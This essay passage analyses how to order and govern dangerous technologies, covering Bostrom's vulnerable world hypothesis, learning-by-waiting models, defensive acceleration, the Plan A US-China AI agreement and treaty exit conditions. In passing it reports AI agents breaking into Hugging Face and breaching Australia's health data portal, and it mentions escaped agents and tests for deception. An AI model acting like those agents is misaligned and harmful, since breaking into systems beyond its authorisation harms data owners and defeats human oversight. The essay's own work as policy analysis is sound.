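*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In its model, large organisations get new capabilities first, and small ones, which might include terrorists, get them T years later. If capabilities grow by a fraction g each year, large organisations are ahead by a factor of (1 + g)ᵀ. With a lag of twenty years, this factor is about 1.5 when g is 2 per cent and 2.2 when it is 4 per cent, so faster science helps large organisations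 defend against small ones. This advantage shrinks if AI gives small groups some capabilities earlier, and it disappears if they get every capability as soon as large organisations do. The model also doesn't cover harm that a large organisation causes by mistake, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by agents belonging to one of the world's largest AI companies.

The gap lasts until people actually use the protection. Permissive action links, which lock a nuclear weapon until someone enters a code, date from the 1960s. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, notes that resentment in the US military delayed their introduction for years, and that someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

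### Ordering, gradualness and distance in time

The online essay *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* separates three reasons for wanting a technology to come later. In a comment below it, a reader gives an example of each from biotechnology.

The order of developments matters for benchtop DNA printers, which would let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of buying it from a company. It would be better if they became cheap only after good software existed to screen out dangerous sequences. This reason for delay lasts only until the software works, however long that takes.

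Gradual release might matter for gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. Releasing them in small steps would give biologists time to see how they behave. People get more warning of a technology's dangers when it arrives gradually, and they can do more to protect against those dangers once they know roughly what they are.

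The case for delaying germline editing rests more on the value of extra time. Scientists who want a long public discussion first want to give norms and institutions time to develop, including ones nobody has thought of yet, rather than to wait for a particular invention.

These aims can conflict. If AI companies stopped training larger models for three years while chipmakers kept producing chips, the companies could use all those chips at once when the pause ended, and AI might advance in a sudden jump. In that case, the pause would have delayed progress but made it less gradual. Anyone proposing a delay should therefore say what it is for. A government that cares about the order of developments, for example, would do better to spend money on screening software than on slowing the printers.

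### Superintelligence or molecular manufacturing first

The oldest dispute about order concerns superintelligence and molecular manufacturing. Bostrom argued that superintelligence should come first. He thought a destructive nanomachine would be considerably easier to build than a defence against it, so there would be a dangerous period before the defence was ready. A superintelligent system could shorten that period by helping to design the defences, whereas nanomachines would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that if they faced those first, they would have its help with the other dangers.

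His reasoning depends on how much riskier superintelligence becomes if it comes early. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and molecular manufacturing 10 per cent. If molecular manufacturing comes first, the world has to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and cuts the other risk to 1 per cent, the total is about 21 per cent. But if putting superintelligence first leaves less time to make it safe, its own risk goes up, and once that passes about 27 per cent, putting it first no longer lowers the total.

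*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes the possibility of haste more seriously. It treats AI as probably the largest step risk, so delaying it another year might reduce the total risk even if nobody could slow nanotechnology or synthetic biology. It does not recommend waiting centuries, because the other technologies would arrive in the meantime. Sandberg adds that even a superintelligent system might not be able to handle some dangers, and that its existence might create new ones.

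AI has advanced quickly and molecular manufacturing hardly at all, which is the order Bostrom preferred, though no one steered events that way. His argument is a poor reason to hurry AI today, since molecular manufacturing shows no sign of arriving soon. Engineered organisms are a nearer danger, but there the case for early AI is mixed, because AI's help with biology can be used for harm as well as protection.

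### Enhanced people and emulated brains

Some people would prefer humans to become smarter before machines do. In 2002, Bostrom saw a strong case for vigorously pursuing intelligence augmentation, though he admitted that it would also help evil people pursue their ambitions. Smarter researchers would presumably build advanced AI sooner, but in *Superintelligence* he suggested that they might help even more with safety. Engineers can improve an AI system by trial and error, but making it safe depends more on foresight if the first serious failure could leave no chance to correct it.

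Timing is a serious problem for this plan. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, and nobody knows how to safely edit an embryo to make a large difference. Even if someone did it in 2027, the child would be unlikely to finish a doctorate before the 2050s. Brain-machine interfaces could help adults sooner, but they do not yet enhance healthy people. Enhancement therefore makes sense as a way to prepare for AI only if advanced AI is decades away or someone delays it that long. Germline editing would also bring heritable risks.

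Brain emulation, or uploading, would mean scanning a human brain in great detail and reproducing its workings on a computer. An emulated person would presumably start with human motives, so other people would have some idea what to expect. This might make emulation a safer route to superintelligence than designing a mind from scratch. Emulation was also Bostrom's main exception to his preferred order, since molecular manufacturing would make the scanning much easier.

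The objection is that, long before anyone could copy a whole brain, engineers doing emulation research might learn enough about its circuits to build a powerful AI system that borrows some of them and has no human motives. Bostrom's book calls this a technology coupling, meaning that work on a technology people want tends to bring about one they don't. Emulated people would also probably build other AI, so the world would go through two dangerous transitions. Bostrom thought that emulation first would make the second safer, but that the total risk was very unclear, so his view is a weak basis for spending billions on brain scanning.

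### Safety research before capability

The ordering with the most support today is to learn how to make AI systems safe before making them much more capable. Sandberg argues that disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before there is a way to ensure its safety. Hardly anyone disputes that this order would be desirable, but people disagree about whether safety research can get ahead of work on capabilities.

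Some safety research clearly can't be done before capable systems exist. Nobody could have observed an attack like the one on Hugging Face before agents were capable of it, and researchers who had worked only on the models of 2020 would have learned little about how to stop such attacks. A developer can reasonably say that it needs capable systems in order to study them. But the same argument would justify any amount of capability research, so it needs a limit. For example, a company could study its existing systems for a year before training a stronger one, and it would still have plenty to study.

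Safety research can also speed up progress in capability. OpenAI trained its models on human ratings of their answers partly to make them follow people's intentions. The method also made ChatGPT a product people wanted to use, and the sales helped pay for more powerful models. Reliable systems are worth more, so a company may do this kind of safety work without encouragement. Public money would change the order of developments more if it went to work that brings no sales, such as tests for deception or methods for shutting down agents that have escaped.

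Slowing down during a dangerous period makes it safer only if someone is reducing the danger in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models rules for pacing AI and varies how productive safety research is. When the research was only a quarter as productive as in the standard case, a rule that sets a ceiling on risk raised the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Developers had to go much more slowly to stay under the ceiling, and a small monthly risk added up over the extra months. The result is sensitive to how the model measures danger, so the figure itself means little, but the general point is sound.

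### Learning by waiting

Even if nobody invents any protection, waiting may reveal whether a technology is harmful. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each of an economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

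Society starts with a probability μ₀ that the technology is the dangerous kind. If it is, the disaster arrives at a rate of λ per year. Each quiet year is mildly reassuring, and after t of them the probability has fallen to

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) ÷ (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀).

In their worked example, Acemoglu and Lensman set μ₀ at 20 per cent and λ at 0.05, so that a disaster, if there is one, takes twenty years on average. After twenty quiet years the probability is about 8 per cent, and after forty it is about 3 per cent. A sector should switch when

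gain now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck,

where η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. They put η at one half, and let the yearly damage range from one to five times what the sector produces. The sectors with the least to lose switch first and the others follow, slowly and then faster. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the last sector switches after about 40 years.

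If the new technology improves 1.8 points faster, adoption takes almost 60 years. In the model, people should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly because damage is assumed to grow with capability, so the technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices less. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's benefits.

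Private firms would switch to a new technology too early, because they ignore harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with taxes that differ by sector, or by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. Unlike a uniform tax, the second remedy can delay adoption in a sector where the technology is highly profitable for firms and highly dangerous for everyone else.

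The model's weakest assumption is that evidence about the disaster arrives at the same speed whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. On the figures above, with the smaller growth advantage, even the safest sector should wait about 18 years before switching. During those years nobody would be using the technology, yet society would grow steadily more confident that it is safe. The assumption might hold for flaws that researchers can find in a laboratory, but it is hard to believe for disinformation or damage to children's learning, which show up when people use the product.

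Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes the opposite, that regulators learn from real use, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption because harms come to light sooner. Both views can be right about different harms, depending on whether people can find a harm in a small trial and whether they can undo it afterwards. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, would let regulators choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, after which they would release the system or withdraw it.

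In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by use with learning by waiting. They recommend that regulators cap how much a technology may expand in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. In their model, this rule gives the best guarantee against the worst case, even when a firm knows more than its regulator and cares less about harm. The regulator must be able to measure expansion and enforce the cap. None of these models is much help in analysing a disaster that a single laboratory could cause before anyone had adopted the technology.

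### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. The forum essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* describes it as a variation on Bostrom's idea that puts more emphasis on speeding up defence than on slowing offence. Entrepreneur First, a British company that invests in start-ups, has named a programme after it.

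This version has practical advantages. Nobody has to persuade a rival to stop, and researchers who would fight a cut in their funding usually welcome a new grant. Sandberg also points out that the unilateralist's curse can become a benefit. If twenty funders consider a good vaccine project and nineteen wrongly reject it, the twentieth can still pay for it. But the same freedom lets one overconfident funder pay for a supposedly protective project that the other nineteen were right to refuse.

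Defensive acceleration fails when protection can't come soon enough. In the five-year example, suppose even unlimited money could bring protection forward by only one year, to 2034. The chance of disaster would still be 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 per cent, and only delay could reduce it much further. Mirror bacteria are a harder case, since nobody has a plausible way to protect forests and oceans from them. Defensive acceleration looks strongest for computer security and ordinary infectious disease, where defences exist and money can improve them.

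### What steering requires

To put technologies in a better order, someone has to know which ones are dangerous, and inventors have a poor record of judging this. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces could avoid reflecting radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used it in their stealth bomber project.

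Despite such mistakes, people can still foresee some dangers. Sandberg thinks this is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, or when the technology improves in small steps and spreads slowly. Physicists could tell before anyone built an atomic bomb that nuclear reactions would release far more energy than chemical ones. A large quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in use today, and this is clear enough that Google and the US National Security Agency are already working on replacements. General-purpose technologies are much harder to judge because people find so many uses for them, which makes AI the hardest of the four fields to place in the order.

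Dangerous and protective technologies also share inputs, such as DNA synthesis. AI safety researchers need the same chips as other AI researchers, and many could easily move to better-paid jobs improving capabilities. Broad support for a field may therefore speed up both kinds of technology and leave the gap between them unchanged. Narrow support is better. Funding for screening DNA orders, for example, helps defenders and gives attackers very little.

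Protective work can be dual use. Bostrom recommended surveillance to enforce necessary regulation, but conceded that dictators could use it too. Biologists have proposed self-spreading vaccines for wild animals, which might stop a disease before it reached people. But knowing how to make a vaccine spread would also help someone make a disease spread. Sandberg suggests delivering the vaccine without a live virus instead.

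Finally, someone has to choose the order and pay for it. Nielsen (2024) describes the difficulty as aligning the values and institutions of a liberal society, including the market, with differential development. Markets are good at funding what customers want now. A vaccine against a virus that nobody has released has few customers, so governments or charities must usually pay. They can do a good deal through grants and purchasing, but they don't have enough power to delay rivals who ignore the order. Early rules are also hard to write while a technology is still changing.

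### Low-emission energy

The best evidence that policy can change the order of developments comes from energy, where governments deliberately promoted solar and other low-emission power as substitutes for fossil fuels. Sandbrink and colleagues open with this example. Solar power was at first too expensive to compete, but its price fell fairly regularly, by about 20 per cent each time the total number of panels shipped doubled. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price of a panel to about 11 per cent of the original (0.8¹⁰).

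Governments took advantage of this curve by paying for research and subsidising early panels. This increased shipments, which lowered the price and attracted buyers who needed less subsidy. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, since manufacturers also learned from related industries, though how much can't be known. Still, solar power would probably be more expensive today if governments had waited for the market to develop it. The case supports the claim in *Differential technology development* (2022) that steering can help even late in the spread of a harmful technology.

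Solar power is a less useful precedent for the more frightening technologies. Governments sped up a substitute, which is much easier than holding back something dangerous that people want. Buyers also had a selfish reason to switch once the price fell, because a panel produces electricity they can use. And climate damage grows with total emissions, so replacing half the world's coal plants does a lot of good even if the other half keep running. But keeping half the laboratories from releasing an organism that spreads by itself may achieve nothing.

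## The view that one binding international regime is needed

Supporters of a single international regime argue that controlling only some laboratories may achieve nothing. They want binding rules for every state and company able to cause a disaster, and an authority strong enough to enforce them. Even a treaty with 190 members may fail if forbidden work moves to the few countries outside it. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) adds that no country will halt AI training for long while others continue. Guerreschi heads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after the 1946 US proposal to put atomic energy under international control. He sees a similar problem with safety research, because even a perfectly safe design would not help unless every frontier laboratory had to use it.

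The case for a single regime is that separate treaties for each technology, even if every state joined them, would leave gaps where technologies meet. Suppose one treaty limits the training of large AI systems and another governs dangerous microbes. A company could release a model too small for the first treaty to cover, whose only dangerous use is helping people design viruses. AI inspectors would count the company's chips and find no violation, and the biologists inspecting laboratories under the second treaty would not examine the model. Negotiators could close this gap with an extra clause, but only after somebody had noticed it.

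### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

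Bostrom's example is the atomic bomb, which requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to produce. But nobody knew this in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard first thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass, and they could not have kept the method secret for long, because physics students would have rediscovered it. In Bostrom's optimistic version of this history, many cities are destroyed and the police execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials.

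Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

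The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely, with many pursuing their own gain and a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Like his completion conjecture, it sets no date, so history cannot refute it.

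### Four ways to be vulnerable

If nuclear weapons were easy to make, the world would be at the mercy of its most destructive individuals. A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, but a single group could threaten civilisation if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions.

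Civilisation could also be vulnerable if powerful states had good reasons to do something terrible. For example, if missile submarines were easy to track, a country could destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack. Each side might then strike first for fear that the other was about to. Bostrom suggests in a note that a race to superintelligence could work similarly. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it was safe and losing its lead to a more reckless rival.

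A third possibility is a much worse version of global warming, in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Billions of people, each doing slight damage because it was convenient, could together cause a disaster even if none of them wanted one or could cause one alone.

Finally, responsible people might destroy civilisation by mistake. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to release about 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom considers it lucky that the error was not in the earlier calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. A world regime would do little to prevent what he counts as a pure accident, since well-coordinated governments would also have caused it.

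### Policing people and governing states

Bostrom first considers changing what people want. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to destroy it with a new weapon. If there are a million of them, and the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale of six tenfold steps from one to a million, halving the million removes only log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of a step. The risk therefore falls by 0.3 ÷ 6, or 5 per cent.

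He therefore turns to two stronger remedies. Preventive policing would let states stop practically anyone from carrying out a seriously illegal act. Effective global governance would make states cooperate even where they had strong reasons to cheat or stay out.

The policing would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If 8,000 people tried to release a deadly germ and the police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, eight would still succeed. To keep the chance of even one success below 1 per cent, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

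Bostrom illustrates what this might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, which he calls, presumably with irony, a "freedom tag". AI programs screen for suspicious activity, and officers decide whether to send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that at $140 a person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

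Global governance would deal with states. A world authority could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspect them for compliance, or keep its own arsenal to deter breakout, meaning a secret or sudden advance by a state that had agreed to hold back. This might be enough to prevent excessive emissions without monitoring individuals, because a few cheats don't matter there. Protecting the world against an easily made germ would require both global governance and the monitoring of individuals. A state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed one, however well run it was otherwise.

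Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears, because governments could then have only hours or days to respond, whereas international negotiations often take decades. During the Cold War all sides accepted that a nuclear war could kill them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. This example also casts doubt on his remedy, because states that could not agree to remove a danger they all recognised are unlikely to create a world authority to deal with an invention nobody has made.

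### Earlier designs

Practical proposals have been narrower. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded in the United States in 2002, wanted a single international administration for molecular manufacturing. They argued that it would be safest to have only one development programme and then let people everywhere use its machines under restrictions. Each machine would make only products that the administration had approved. Whoever approved the designs would therefore have enormous power over what the world could manufacture.

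The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation with roots in Canada, proposed an International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies in the early 2000s. The convention would operate through the United Nations and cover all emerging fields, so that gaps between treaties left no technology uncovered. Governments would assess new technologies early, including their social effects, and the public would take part. This design has the widest coverage but the least power to enforce its decisions. It might delay a harmless product, such as a coating, for years and still be unable to stop work in a secret laboratory.

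The usual model for an international AI regime is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested a similar agency for projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, but would leave individual countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

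The IAEA cannot force a state to comply. Its governing board can report violations to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, are both permanent members. If an AI agency relied on the Security Council for enforcement, either country could veto action against itself, even though these are the states the agency would most need to restrain.

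### Plan A

The most detailed recent design is Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published in July 2026. The group's announcement of *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and let AI advance under a shared ceiling. They pause in 2035, when systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the scenario. The reasoning, as summarised in Axios' *First look* (2026), is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

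Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a commentary by Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains what the agreement would cover. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides could inspect. Later they would confine AI-driven industry to monitored zones, partly to prevent its use in making biological weapons or mirror life. This would close many of the gaps between technologies, but it would also expand the regime from tracking chips to supervising much of the world's industry.

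Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing, without a single global regulator. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project and used to work at OpenAI, discussed it with Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). If the agreement collapsed, the rivals would destroy the computing capacity built since it began. They could do this with remote switches, or by putting new data centres where the other side could easily destroy them, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

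The project's members give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe, though he thinks every alternative is worse. The plan would slow change compared with what he otherwise expects, but the economy would still double about once a year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have jobs by 2037. Readers who doubt these forecasts have less reason to want such an intrusive agreement.

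The plan covers inspection in detail but only briefly covers how governments would settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, quotes an episode set in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries. In general, practices become illegal when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider them unsafe.

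The essay objects that international agreements are supposed to replace such contests with rules, and that neither government is likely to let its rival cripple its economy without first agreeing on a procedure for disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that even the loose version improves on the present situation. That may be true, but the reply does little to explain what happens when the two sides disagree, which a president would want to know.

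### How strong control could go wrong

One objection is that an authority able to prevent every disaster could also prevent many other things, and Bostrom concedes much of it. Intense surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. Even without persecution, people who knew that everything they said was recorded might become guarded and conventional. If a tyranny governed the whole world, people could not flee it, as some can now, and there would be no foreign governments to put pressure on it.

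A regime could also serve its founders without becoming a tyranny. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members to acquire such weapons. An AI agreement could likewise let two countries decide what everyone else may build. Bostrom admits that one dominant superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would, in theory, be enough for his purposes. He argues that someone must be able to stop the disaster, whether or not they were elected.

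A world regime might also make a mistake permanent. If one country bans a harmless line of research, scientists elsewhere can continue, and their success shows that the ban was wrong. If a world authority had stopped all work on nanoscale particles in 2000, mRNA vaccines might not exist, and nobody would know they were possible. Bostrom calls global governance a possible "single point of failure" for this reason. A regime captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would discredit that ideology.

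The chance of capture adds up over time. If the chance of disaster without a regime is 0.2 per cent a year, it comes to 18 per cent over a century. A regime might cut the yearly chance to 0.05 per cent but add a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of falling permanently into the wrong hands. The two risks together would come to about 14 per cent over a century, a modest improvement if permanent tyranny is as bad as the disaster. If the regime lasted ten years, its risk of capture would be only about 1 per cent. A temporary regime is therefore much easier to defend, provided the danger it was set up to prevent has passed when it ends.

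Plan A's treatment of privacy is a concrete example of the worry. According to the critical essay, AI services that promise to keep no record of customers' requests could use computing equal to at most 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips worldwide, while services without that promise could use the equivalent of 100 billion, a million times as much. In a society that used AI for nearly everything, governments could read almost anything. The plan's author answered that the plan would still work if private services had a much larger share. Another reader replied that the governments carrying it out would always prefer a version without the privacy rules, and that China would have no reason to insist on them.

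Kokotajlo's best defence is that having no agreement may concentrate power even more. He fears that one to three companies could take over most jobs while choosing their AI systems' values in secret. If he is right, people would have to weigh the regime's dangers against rule by a few companies. But accepting those dangers would bring much less benefit if he is wrong about how fast AI will advance.

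### States without frontier developers

Most states have no frontier AI developer but would still have to follow the rules. The regime's founders would have to persuade or press them to join. Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries in Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would comply in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Astral Codex Ten calls their inclusion a "nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, since these countries could do little with AI by themselves.

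Guerreschi makes the same point about power when he says that a treaty with 100 signatories would not matter without the United States and China. But AI can harm a country that has no AI industry, as happened in Australia when an OpenAI agent breached the country's health data portal. Such a country's citizens have a claim to be heard whether or not their government could obstruct the agreement.

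Some of these states would have more bargaining power than their observer status suggests. Taiwan makes many of the most advanced chips, and Plan A would eventually include every country that controls part of the supply chain. Mongolia and Canada might also want a proper vote in return for hosting data centres deliberately sited where a foreign power could easily destroy them.

### Safeguards against abuse

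Bostrom's main technical safeguard is "structured transparency". A surveillance system would work only if several independent parties gave permission, and officials would see only the information they needed, with faces and names removed where possible. If three parties must agree and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But if each honest party also has a 5 per cent chance of failing to answer in an emergency, the system will fail to act about 14 per cent of the time. Requiring more parties to agree therefore protects against abuse but makes a quick response less likely. The protection is also much weaker if the same government appoints all three parties.

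Another safeguard is to limit the regime's purpose. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as destroying a city, and settling only those disputes between states that could devastate civilisation. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of everyone owning a DNA synthesiser. These measures would provide much protection without requiring anyone to wear a camera.

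Plan A relies more on transparency and spreading power. Companies would publish how they train their systems, and several companies in different countries would reach similar levels of capability. But around 2040, once people were certain that AI systems were fully trustworthy, governments would give those systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, so a president attempting a coup could not use the missiles. This would be extremely hard to reverse if people had misjudged the systems, so the plan's other safeguards matter most before that decision.

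### How an agreement could end

An agreement that ends on schedule is less likely to turn into permanent rule. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys eight earlier arrangements, including treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the ozone layer. None of them sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its goal. Their rules on ending mostly concern expiry dates and members that want to leave. The omission is understandable in a ban on germ warfare, because nobody expects germ warfare to become acceptable, but it would be serious in an AI agreement whose supporters promise to lift the limits one day.

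Finke imagines that NATO members and China have agreed to a ceiling on computing like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, and asks what conditions should be met before they raise it. He proposes four tests for a condition, in order of priority. It should accurately reflect whether the risk has fallen, leave states enough sovereignty that they don't feel trapped, be verifiable by the parties, and have worked in earlier agreements. His grades for five of the conditions show how hard it is to satisfy all four tests.

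| Condition for raising the limit or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

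A fixed end date for the limits is easy to check, but reaching it doesn't show that AI has become safe. Companies that expect the limits to lapse can also spend the last year preparing to race. A requirement that no incidents occur is easy to manipulate, since anyone who wants the limits to continue can cause one. Progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope, comes closest to what people care about, but experts would have to judge it, and governments might not accept their verdict.

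Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and be accepted by the member states. If the states failed to agree, they could extend the term by two years or end the agreement. Unlike the ozone treaties, which deferred binding limits until research had advanced, Finke's proposal would impose the limits at once and defer only the conditions for lifting them. He cannot grade his own recommendation for accuracy because nobody has written those conditions yet.

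Finke would let a state withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it. He has in mind an outside state suddenly obtaining enough chips to catch up. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If no outside state could catch up this way, he would leave out the clause, because states have used such clauses controversially in the past.

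A single binding regime is weakest when its members disagree. Under Finke's rule, a state that wanted to race could reject every proposal for five years and then refuse an extension. If limits instead stayed until every member agreed to lift them, one state could keep them forever, perhaps because it was behind. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members decide, which avoids both problems but gives that group more power. Plan A also expects any agreement to break down eventually. *Executive summary*, a review of the plan, gives this as the plan's main reason for not stopping altogether.

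### Testing whether control stays accountable

Nobody has operated a world regime of this strength, so the evidence must come from more limited ones. One useful sign would be whether powerful founding states accept inspections and rulings against themselves. The IAEA's record is mixed. Many states admit its inspectors, but the five recognised nuclear-weapon states do so voluntarily and exclude their military sites. An agreement under which American and Chinese inspectors regularly worked in each other's data centres would be a much better test.

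Engineers could test the technical safeguards before anyone relied on them. They could build a small monitoring system, pay hostile experts to try to obtain private information from it, and publish the results. If the experts repeatedly succeeded, that would be strong evidence against a larger system. Their failure would be weaker evidence in its favour, because a government running the system would have powers that the experts lacked.

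The most important evidence would be whether officials gave up their powers on time. The US Congress set a four-year limit on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made most of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the others, which lasted until 2020. A five-year agreement covering only the largest AI data centres would show whether states can keep to such a limit, and would do limited harm if they could not. Requiring everyone to wear a camera could not be tested safely in the same way, because people who disliked the result would have nowhere private to organise against it.

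## The view that many partial rules work better than one regime

An agreement that covers one danger and expires after five years is easier to test and abandon than a world authority. Some people therefore oppose building such an authority and would rely instead on many overlapping rules, each covering one use or risk under whichever institution suits it.

Negotiators can agree on partial rules sooner because they don't have to settle everything at once. UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in 2025 without first agreeing on what to do about AI or engineered microbes. Partial rules are also easier to correct. If one country's limit on nanoparticles in food is too strict, its officials can loosen it without reopening a treaty, and they can check whether looser limits have harmed anyone in neighbouring countries.

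### Regime complexes

A regime complex is a group of institutions with partly overlapping mandates, none of which has authority over the others. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the idea to AI, arguing that no single world body could handle so many different problems while the leading powers distrust each other. The search for one institution seemed to be over in 2024, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty and Plan A have since revived it.

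Climate policy already works this way. Governments negotiate under a UN framework convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the science, the Green Climate Fund pays for projects in poorer countries, and the C40 network links city governments. The IPCC cannot order the fund to pay for anything, and mayors can act while their national governments hesitate. Climate is a favorable example, though, because partial compliance helps far more with emissions than with engineered microbes. The Carnegie study itself cites cyberspace as a warning, since discord among the major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented.

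### Who would do what

According to the study, a regime complex for AI has four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits and protecting collective security. These functions need different members.

Scientific assessment should include nearly every country, because governments are more likely to accept findings that their own experts helped to write. An assessment body would report what AI systems can do and what effects they have, and leave others to decide how to respond. The report that 28 countries commissioned at Britain's 2023 AI summit was a start.

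Companies need to help write standards because they know how the systems work, and civil society groups need to take part so they can object when companies propose lenient standards. A standards body could define a test of whether AI agents stay within their instructions, and national regulators could then require developers' agents to pass it. Engineers could update the test every year without asking a parliament to change the law.

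Emergency communication has to be fast, so it works best among a few governments. If the planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents had 190 members, it would be slower and probably less candid. But other countries would need a way to receive warnings, as Australia's experience with its health data portal suggests.

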